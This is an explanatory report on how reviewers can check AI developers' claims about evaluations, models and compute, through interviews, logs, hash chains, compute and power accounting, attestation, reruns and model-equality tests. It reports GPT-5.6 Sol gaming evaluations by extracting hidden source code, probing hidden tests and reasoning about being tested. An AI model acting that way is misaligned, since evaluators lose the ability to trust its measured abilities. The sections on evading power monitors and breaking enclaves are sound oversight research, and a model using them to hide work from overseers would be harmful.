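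The lowest-risk answer employees could choose was a less than 50% chance that the model met the threshold. Even if all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met it. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, using more neutral wording and surveying more people. Two months earlier, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR had doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

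A reviewer offered a survey like this should ask for the original answers, the dates of any changes and the follow-up messages themselves. Questioning some of the people whose answers the company liked would also help.

METR doubts, based on its own experiments on programmers' productivity, that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work. This problem with the survey could also affect interviews, because people won't necessarily judge better when an outsider asks. The reviewer will learn more by asking employees what they have seen the model do than by asking them to predict what it could do in three months.

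### Cases A, B and C

Interviews have a reasonable chance of exposing the deception in case A if the reviewer concentrates on the evaluation team. Suppose the team has 12 members, including the three who know about the other runs. A reviewer who interviews six members at random has a 91% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If each of the three would speak up half the time when interviewed, the chance that at least one does so is 59%, rising to about 88% if the reviewer interviews all 12 members. That estimate is probably optimistic, because at least one of the three helped to choose which result to report.

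In case B, only the engineer and the manager know about the substitution, and both took part in it. Ten random interviews in a company of 200 would have about a 10% chance of including either of them. The reviewer should ask to speak to whoever set up the interface, but the engineer and the manager may both stick to their story. Employees who know nothing about the deception could be more helpful. If several of them describe the current model routinely finishing a kind of task that the reviewer's version always fails, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that the two models are different.

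Interviews work best in case C. Suppose 40 of the 100 people who work on training and infrastructure know about the missing run. If the reviewer interviewed ten of the 100 at random, at least one would almost certainly know about it, and the reviewer would have about a 90% chance of hearing about it even if each person who knew mentioned it only half the time. Many would have no reason to hide it unless the developer had told them to. Telling dozens of people to lie would be risky and might leave a trail of messages. A careful developer could instead split up the work so that few people realised how large the run was. The reviewer should therefore also ask about any project names that don't appear on the list. Even a passing mention can give the reviewer a name and a rough date to look for in the computing records.

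## Checking records, logs and computing use

A reviewer who has a project name and a rough date from an interview can start searching the developer's records. The best records are those that staff or machines made for everyday work, before anybody expected a reviewer to read them. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, logs each training run to track which chips are busy. The finance department keeps the electricity bills because it has to pay them. The developer has to go back and change a record like this to falsify it, which takes more effort than writing a misleading summary.

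The table shows which records bear on some typical claims.

| Claim | Records inside the company | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test once" | Scheduler's job records; raw test output | Usually nothing, unless the test ran on rented machines |
| "This is the current model" | Deployment log; storage record of the file that holds the model | Customers' dated answers from the model, if it is public |
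| "These are all our large training runs" | Scheduler's job records; saved checkpoints; budget approvals | Cloud invoices, chip deliveries, electricity readings |
| "Training did not reward the chain of thought" | The code that calculates rewards, with its editing history | Nothing |
| "Nobody objected to the release" | Drafts and comments on the decision memo; minutes | Copies that board members kept |

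### Drawing the sample

A large developer may have hundreds of thousands of job records, so the reviewer can read only some of them. If a share p of the records is faulty and the reviewer picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, a reviewer needs a random sample of at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) records, where p is the fraction that are faulty. If 1% are faulty, the reviewer needs 299 records, which take about 50 hours to read at ten minutes each. The reviewer needs 29 records if 10% are faulty and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

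The number of records an auditor needs to check hardly depends on the total. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed system for auditing companies that run language models for customers, relies on this to keep audits cheap. The system can also work with an imperfect check. If the company cheats on 10% of requests and the check recognises only 1% of the bad answers, the auditor can identify 0.1% of all answers as bad and needs to check about 3,000 answers.

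These figures hold only if the reviewer draws the sample. A developer with 1,000 faulty records out of 100,000 can always pick out 299 clean ones. It can also let the reviewer choose from a list from which it has already removed the faulty ones. Financial auditors trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to check that the entries are real, and they guard against omissions by tracing invoices forward to the accounts. A reviewer looking for omissions should likewise pick jobs from the scheduler and check that each one appears on the developer's list, because an omitted job can't turn up in a sample drawn from that list.

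Random sampling is a poor way to find a single altered log. If the developer has altered one log out of 10,000, a sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including it. When the reviewer knows what to look for, such as every job that loaded the hacking test, searching all the records is better.

### Confirmation from outside

A developer can falsify a cloud invoice with a PDF editor. If the reviewer gets the invoice directly from the cloud provider, the developer would need an accomplice there to falsify it, and that person would risk their job and perhaps prosecution to help another company.

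Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a training run. If a dishonest developer could produce an invoice with no trace of the run 90% of the time, receiving such an invoice from the developer lowers the estimate only to about 9%. If a dishonest developer could get the cloud provider to send such an invoice only 5% of the time, receiving one from the provider lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. These percentages are invented, but the difference would be large with any plausible ones.

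Outside the developer, reviewers can mainly ask cloud providers, chip suppliers and power companies. Some developers own their data centres, and Google also designs its own AI chips, so reviewers have fewer outside companies to ask. Other developers rent from cloud companies that own shares in them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip maker could collude with the party under inspection, especially if both are in the same country.

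Outside confirmation also fails if the client controls how it reaches the reviewer. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trustee accounts, most recently at two banks in the Philippines, but the money didn't exist. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there. In June 2020, the two Philippine banks said the documents about their accounts were false. EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 financial statements, and the company filed for insolvency a week later.

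EY had papers that looked like confirmation from outsiders, but they had come through people with a connection to the client. Under ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmations, auditors must keep control of the requests themselves. An AI reviewer could do this in four steps:

1. The developer signs a letter that allows its suppliers to answer.
2. The reviewer finds each supplier's contact details independently.
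3. The reviewer asks about every account held by the developer or its affiliates, instead of only the account numbers on the developer's list.
4. The supplier replies straight to the reviewer, who calls back through the supplier's main switchboard to check that the reply is genuine.

### Hash commitments and chained logs

Most of a developer's records exist only inside the company, so the developer could alter them after learning what the reviewer wants. A hash commitment makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody has found a practical way to recover a file from its code or to make two files with the same code.

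Suppose the developer in case A finishes a test run in September and the reviewer arrives in December:

1. In September, the developer adds a long random string to the log and computes the code. Without the random string, someone could work out a short log by guessing, for example by computing the code for every score from 0 to 100.
2. It sends the code to the reviewer the same day. The reviewer learns nothing about the contents.
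3. In December, the developer hands over the log and the random string.
4. The reviewer computes the code again. If it matches the one from September, nobody has changed the log since then.

A chained log does this for a whole series of entries. The developer computes each code from the new entry and the previous code, so every code depends on everything before it. In a toy version, the developer multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the new score, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain below starts from 500 and uses the five scores in case A. The last two columns show what happens if the developer later changes the 46 to 26.

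| Run | Score | Code | Score after the change | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 576 | 31 | 576 |
| 2 | 46 | 953 | 26 | 933 |
| 3 | 22 | 652 | 22 | 32 |
| 4 | 38 | 310 | 38 | 33 |
| 5 | 27 | 664 | 27 | 53 |

The change affects every later code, so a reviewer who had only the last one, 664, would notice it. The toy rule has only 997 possible codes, so a cheating developer could quickly find false scores that also give 664 as the last code. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, which makes that search impractical.

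The developer has to send the codes outside the company promptly. Otherwise, it can change the 46, recompute the rest of the chain and hand over a consistent forgery.

Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody changed the log after the reviewer received the code. The developer could have entered 26 in the first place or never logged the run. It could also keep two chains and show the reviewer whichever suits it.

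Reviewers can spot missing runs more easily if the scheduler automatically logs each test when it starts, before the developer knows the score. If the developer then leaves out a bad result, the log still has an entry for that run with no result attached, which the developer would have to explain. To avoid this, the developer would have to run the tests outside the normal system from the start, since it can't tell in advance which ones will go badly.

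### Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting is a way of looking for training runs that the developer never declared. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal version, in which a developer proves what all its work was and shows that the total matches the capacity of its data centres. The basic sum is

unexplained remainder = chips × hours × peak speed × utilisation − declared operations.

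Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice.

Suppose the developer in case C has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. They run all year, or 8,760 hours. At peak speed they would do 3.15 × 10²⁷ operations. The true utilisation is 40%, so they actually do 1.26 × 10²⁷. The developer declares nine-tenths of that, 1.135 × 10²⁷. What the reviewer finds depends on the utilisation the reviewer assumes:

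| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.135 × 10²⁷ | 0 |
| 40% | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 44% | 1.39 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The developer can hide the missing run by claiming a utilisation of 36%. The largest run a developer could hide this way is the peak capacity multiplied by the width of the utilisation range the reviewer finds plausible. For a range of 36% to 44%, that is 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or twice the run in case C. To expose the run in case C, the reviewer would need a range less than four percentage points wide.

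Accounting for all of a developer's computing use is difficult. According to Baker and colleagues, chip utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers have matched the two. Training runs commonly reach about 50%. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run that a company declares as 10²⁵ operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Because an honest developer may therefore have a large gap between its declared computing and its chips' capacity, a dishonest one can blame a similar gap on repeated calculations.

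One method Baker and colleagues describe assumes that declared work ran efficiently, so that the developer can't hide undeclared work by claiming low utilisation. The reviewer divides the declared operations by a high estimate of each chip's speed to get the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) the work should have taken. But this can make an honest developer look guilty. If the reviewer assumed 50% utilisation and the true figure was 40%, a developer that had declared everything would still have 175 million of its 876 million chip-hours unexplained, twice as many as the missing run used.

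Accounting for chip-hours job by job may be more practical. The missing run took 87.6 million chip-hours, equivalent to 40,000 chips running for three months. The developer has to tell the reviewer either that those chips were idle, which electricity readings could contradict, or that other jobs were using them. The reviewer can test the second claim by sampling those jobs and examining their logs and checkpoints.

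The reviewer also has to check that declared work happened, since a developer could invent jobs to fill the gap. For the everyday work of answering users, this check may take little computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that recomputing 3,200 sampled outputs from a large model would take about 0.001% of a day's computing at the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. Longer outputs and bigger samples could raise this to about 0.16%.

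### What a power meter can add

Chips need electricity to compute, and a reviewer can measure how much they use without relying on the developer's software. But the energy used doesn't reveal the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy Nvidia A100 chips used per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format. Even within one common format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying and where it stored them.

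A chip can use the same energy for a few operations that each need a lot of energy or many that each need little. In one demonstration, a chip did hidden work equal to 41% of its peak capacity while drawing the same energy as a run with no hidden work. The researchers calculated that in the worst case an energy meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of peak capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

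The worst case falls to 5.9% only if the reviewer reruns the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and assumes that the hidden work resembles the kinds already measured. No method of checking the clock speed on site is ready to use. The missing run in case C comes to only 4% of peak capacity, so a developer that managed to mix it in thinly with declared work might escape detection even if all three conditions were met. A meter would easily expose a developer that used whole chips for the secret run and called them idle. These measurements come from single chips, and nobody has worked out the equivalent limits for a whole data centre.

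Power readings can also help identify the kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of an Nvidia H200 from outside, because an operator can fake the chip's own readings. They could distinguish training from inference (the use of a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

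*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that recorded a baseline of declared work on one chip and flagged anything that differed from it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the baseline recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of honest baseline was enough to stop it detecting one kind of hidden training. As with Wirecard's bank documents, the inspected party could influence the evidence that the check relied on.

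A whole data centre is easier to meter than thousands of separate chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report that one meter, with a 1% false-alarm rate, detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The data were simulated, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use could set off the detector. The method would suit a site whose owner says it only runs models for customers. A reviewer would learn less from it in case C, because that developer openly trains models all year.

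### Anthropic's effective-compute figures

METR had a related problem in 2025, when Anthropic gave it estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models. METR defines this as the computation that a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. The estimate therefore combines growth in actual computing with improvement in methods, so if a developer uses four times as much computing and its methods are three times as efficient, effective computing power grows twelvefold.

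At first, Anthropic told METR only a little about how it had made the estimates. It later explained how it had estimated the improvement in methods, and discussed whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-bench, a software engineering test, fitted a projection from early in one stage of its training. METR still could not directly verify the figures.

Invoices and job records could have confirmed the growth in actual computing, but suppliers don't know how much a developer's methods have improved. To check that, a reviewer would have to repeat some small training experiments with the old and new methods, or at least pick several from the developer's logs and check the calculations. This matters if a safety argument relies on a new model being only modestly more powerful than an old one. In the example above, a developer could report sixfold growth by halving its estimate of the improvement in methods,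 without falsifying any invoices.

### Proofs of training

A reviewer may also want to know whether a model came from the training run that the developer describes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways for a developer to prove which data produced a model. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that its training will use, so it can't pick convenient ones afterwards. The verifier also tests checkpoints from the training run. Models briefly do unusually well on data they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the developer says it used at that point. These methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proving that training took place.

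Rerunning the training would be a more direct check, but different chips round and add numbers differently, so even an honest rerun produces a slightly different model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They forced every calculation into a fixed order and published a hash for each training step. Anyone can repeat a single step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result.

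The training took about a month on 48 H100 chips and cost roughly five times as much as an optimised run. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to pay that for its largest models. Checking a random sample of steps can also miss tampering, because a developer can plant a hidden behaviour with only a few pieces of data. If the developer had tampered with one of the run's roughly 85,000 steps, a reviewer who checked 299 at random would have had a 0.35% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to divide up the steps and check the whole run.

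Another approach lets a developer prove how well a model performs on a test without revealing the model. With zkLLMPoT, the developer first commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them before committing. The developer then produces a cryptographic proof of how well the committed model does on the questions. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the operations they benchmarked. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

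None of these methods can show that the developer had no other training runs.

### Hardware attestation and secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such an enclave can prove to an outsider what is running inside it:

1. The computer loads the program and data into the enclave.
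2. The processor computes a hash of what it has loaded.
3. It signs a report containing the hash, using a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

In case B, hardware attestation could use signatures from the hardware to prove which checkpoint was answering the reviewer's questions. With detailed logs of the software and data, the signatures can also support claims about past work, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

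*Attestable Audits* (2025) had already proposed running safety tests this way, and Google's trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 showed that it could work with a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method mainly as a way to stop models from training on test questions. AVERI ran one evaluation, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own unreleased prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

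The Google trial ran on Google's own cloud, which matters because of an attack on enclaves called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys. Someone with those keys can run AI work outside the protected environment while the attestation still looks valid. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it runs its own data centre, though an outside hacker rarely would. The reviewer should therefore prefer machines that a third party houses and guards.

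Attestation also covers only what the processor measured. The security company Trail of Bits audited a system that WhatsApp had built to process private messages with AI inside enclaves. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the hash, so a malicious insider could have added harmful code without changing the hash. An AI developer could likewise leave the approved program untouched and alter something the hash didn't cover.

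*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that enclaves on AI chips needed more research and development before governments could rely on them. Some of that work is under way. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on testing models while keeping the model, the data or the questions confidential. For now, attestation makes it harder for a developer to swap a file, but it is much weaker against a developer willing to tamper with its own hardware.

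### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about showing these records to outsiders. A rival could save months of work by reading a training recipe, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model itself. Reviewers who work with several competing companies are also attractive targets for hackers.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its answers. Staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but can't remove it, and they are a burden for a small organisation.

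The reviewer can reduce the risk further by asking for the least sensitive record that would settle the question. To look for the missing run in case C, a reviewer needs only job names, dates and chip-hours. From these, a competitor could learn how much the developer trains but little about its methods. More sensitive files can stay on the company's premises. Baker and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspectors, who read the logs of their monitoring equipment on site under the owner's supervision. Given these options, a developer can reasonably refuse to let its weights leave the building, but it has a much weaker case for refusing to show a list of jobs.

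### Cases A, B and C

In case A, the reviewer should search the scheduler for every job that loaded the hacking test. If the developer only left the other four runs out of its report, the scheduler will still list all five. If it deleted the records of those four, gaps in the job numbers or an old backup may reveal the deletion. A developer that planned ahead could have run the tests on a separate machine. Compute accounting would not detect this, because five runs that each used 100 chips for ten hours would take 5,000 chip-hours out of 876 million.

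In Case B, the reviewer can ask for the hash of the checkpoint behind the interface and compare it with the hash of the model that staff are using. The engineer could type in the expected hash, so the reviewer should watch the computer produce both hashes or rely on attestation. Getting the second hash from a team not involved in the review would also help, because the engineer and the manager would then need another accomplice. The reviewer still has to confirm that the second file is the model staff use, which takes tests as well as records.

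Case C gives the reviewer the most evidence. The reviewer has the suppliers' figures and can question any job on the list, so the developer has to explain how it used 40,000 chips for three months. It could say that its declared runs were slow and needed the extra time, and a reviewer who saw only yearly totals might have to accept that. Job records make this explanation harder to sustain, because the developer would have to falsify the lengths of many runs and make them fit the dates of their checkpoints. The reviewer would probably not detect a secret run a tenth of the size unless someone who had worked on it spoke up, because it would fall within the uncertainty about utilisation.

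## Rerunning evaluations and testing the model in actual use

A reviewer can rerun the developer's tests rather than trust its records of them. If the model is sold to the public, the reviewer can also test it through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer.

### How to rerun a test

A score depends on how the testers ran the test. If a rerun gives a different score, the developer can blame any difference in method, so the reviewers and the developer should agree on five settings in advance.

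| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An earlier version of the model may be weaker |
| Prompts and tools | Poor tools can hide an ability |
| Number of attempts and time limit | A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time |
| Tasks | Leaving out a few hard or easy tasks moves the average |
| Scoring rule | Testers can count a crash, a half-finished task or an attempt to cheat in different ways |

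The procedure then has six steps:

1. Pick tests at random from the developer's full list, and add any that its safety argument leans on heavily.
2. Copy the settings from the developer's original run, and get the developer to sign them.
3. Before seeing any results, decide how large a gap between the two scores would be suspicious.
4. Run the tests and keep every transcript, including those of runs that crash.
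5. If the gap is too large, ask for the developer's raw output and compare the two runs task by task. A gap on a few tasks may come from the scoring. A gap on nearly all of them points to a different checkpoint or different tools.
6. Run the tests again with the best prompts and tools the reviewer can devise.

### Luck and the best of several runs

Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, and a model completes 42% of them on average, just above the 40% threshold for extra safeguards in case A. A single run will rarely score exactly 42%. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves a score, is

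√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. Here it is 4.9 percentage points. For the gap between two runs, it is

√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n).

A common rule is to treat a gap as suspicious if it exceeds two standard errors, which happens by chance about one time in 20.

A developer could run the test several times with identical settings and report only the lowest score, which best supports its safety case.

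| Runs | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one run scores below 40% | Chance that a reviewer's rerun beats the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 52% | 67% |
| 5 | 36% | 84% | 83% |
| 10 | 34% | 97% | 91% |

A developer that runs the evaluation five times will probably get at least one score that lets it skip the safeguards. If it reports 36% and the reviewer's rerun gives 42%, the 6-point gap has a standard error of 6.9 points, so it gives the reviewer no reason for suspicion. The gap would have to be about 14 points to do that. Averaging ten reruns wouldn't help much, because it reduces the random error in the reviewer's result but not in the developer's single score, and a 6-point gap would still be only about 1.2 standard errors.

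The reviewer can do better by looking at many tests together. If the developer reported the lowest of five scores, the reviewer's rerun is in effect a sixth run, so it has a five in six chance of being higher than the reported score. If an honest developer ran the test once and reported the result, that chance is one in two. Suppose the reviewer reruns 20 tests and flags the developer if at least 15 of the reruns score higher than reported. Ignoring ties, this rule would flag an honest developer about 2% of the time and one that always reported the lowest of five scores about 90% of the time.

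The standard errors here are probably too large, because they treat every task as equally hard. In practice, a model solves some tasks every time and others never, so its scores vary less between runs and a developer gains less by picking the best run. The reviewer can measure the real variation by running one test several times. The five in six chance doesn't depend on how large that variation is.

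The developer in case A did something harder to catch. Its scores ranged from 22% to 46%, a spread of 24 points. If the test had 100 tasks and the settings had been identical, chance alone would typically have produced a spread of about 11 points, so most of the difference probably came from the prompts and tools. A reviewer who carefully copied the settings of the 22% run would get about 22% and conclude that the developer had been honest. The sixth step of the procedure is meant to prevent this mistake.

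### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring can change a result even more than luck or tools. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for software tasks the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how the hidden tests would check its work. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

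The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

All three rows use the same model and the same answers, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Dropping the attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

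Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, and finding a way into a hidden test suite is itself a worrying ability. METR normally counts cheating as failure. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

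A developer that wanted its model to look weak could report 11 hours and truthfully describe how it calculated that figure. So a reviewer who reruns a test needs the scoring rule as well as the model. The rule should state what counts as cheating, who decides, and how flagged attempts are scored. METR's rule was at least its usual one, so nobody could have picked it to suit this result. A reviewer should be more suspicious of a rule that the developer adopted after seeing the transcripts, and should publish the score under each reasonable alternative.

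METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore lower a score under METR's rule by writing instructions that make the model more likely to cheat.

### Checking that it is the same model

In case B, a rerun helps only if the reviewer can tell that the interface is running the wrong model. If the stronger model is sold to the public, the reviewer can compare the two. But a model often answers the same question differently each time, so comparing one answer from each isn't enough.

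Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. It works roughly as follows:

1. The reviewer sends the same prompts several times to each interface.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word.
3. The program adds the average match within the first set of answers to the average match within the second, then subtracts twice the average match between the sets.
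4. It shuffles all the answers into two random piles and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If the real result is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose two answers from the reviewer's interface match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the public model. If an answer from the interface and one from the public model match at only 24 on average, the result is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. The result would be close to zero if both ran the same model.

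In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model had been compressed or watermarked. Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

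The test is less reliable when the models are closely related. It always distinguished models from different families, but had only about a 75% chance of telling some Llama models apart. Case B involves two versions of one model, which could be even more alike. But Gao and colleagues had a better than even chance of detecting extra training after just 42 steps, so several weeks of it would probably leave a clear difference. The reviewer can also collect more answers to make the test more sensitive.

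A difference doesn't prove that the developer cheated. *API-TAIL* cites experiments in which a model's answers varied with the software used to serve it, although the weights and settings stayed the same. The public version may also have extra instructions or filters. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. A reviewer would expect the railfree version to answer differently from the public model, so the fair comparison is between the final checkpoint and the public model. If those two differ, the reviewer can run the hacking test on both to find out whether the public model is more capable than the one under review, which is the difference that matters.

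Reviews often take place before a model is released. The reviewer can then record a few hundred of the model's answers to a private set of prompts, send the same prompts to the public model after release, and compare the answers. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to find out whether a service has changed over time.

One check on release day isn't enough, because developers keep updating their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automated monitoring of a model's behavior through its public interface, and want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The reviewer needs a dated list of updates from the developer to tell a routine update from a substitution.

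The reviewer should run these checks through accounts that the developer can't link to the review. This means using different names, ordinary payment cards and several internet connections, and mixing the test prompts with everyday requests.

### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because software in the cars detected when they were being tested. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, outside the standard test conditions.

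The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to show European lawmakers that cleaner diesels were feasible, not to find fraud, and thought the versions sold under stricter American limits would prove it. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the council paid their team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test the American cars.

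In spring 2013 the team put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove them on five routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the makes. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both were Volkswagens. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

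The team had also ruled out some innocent explanations. It had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. Both Volkswagens could run cleanly, since they had met the limit on the official test cycle in a laboratory run by the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The BMW's results suggested that a diesel car could also run cleanly on most roads.

Two kinds of routine check had missed the problem for years. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that carmakers had to retest their own cars after selling them, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Repeating the standard test more often wouldn't have helped, because the software would have recognised the test every time.

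After the road tests, Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and proposed a voluntary recall. Its engineers admitted the deception only in September 2015, more than two years after the drives. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the admission came after EPA and CARB demanded an explanation. The deception affected about 482,000 cars in the United States, with emissions up to 40 times the limit. An AI reviewer who finds a similar gap should expect the developer to offer an innocent explanation at first, and keep testing until that explanation either accounts for the gap or fails.

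An AI model can behave like these cars even if nobody has programmed it to. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Realistic requests through ordinary accounts also help here, because neither the developer nor the model can easily tell that the requests are part of a test.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 involved both a version made specially for the test and a choice among many versions. LMArena runs a leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, on which people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 called Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Meta released Maverick, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules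 after Llama 4 incident*.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests involving Meta's model and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it did significantly worse than the earlier entry, as the news site The Decoder reported. LMArena also changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the earlier entry was a model customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

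Meta replied that the entry was a version optimised for chat, one of many it was trying out. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in the company's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta didn't mention that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said the uneven quality users had noticed came from early technical problems at the services hosting the model.

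Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview. LeCun was on bad terms with the company's leadership by then, but his account fits what LMArena found.

Meta submitted a flattering version for the test and released the ordinary one to the public, the reverse of case B. Outsiders caught this within days because they could use both. Meta's label also shows how a developer can follow the rules and still mislead people if nobody requires it to state that the tested and released models are the same.

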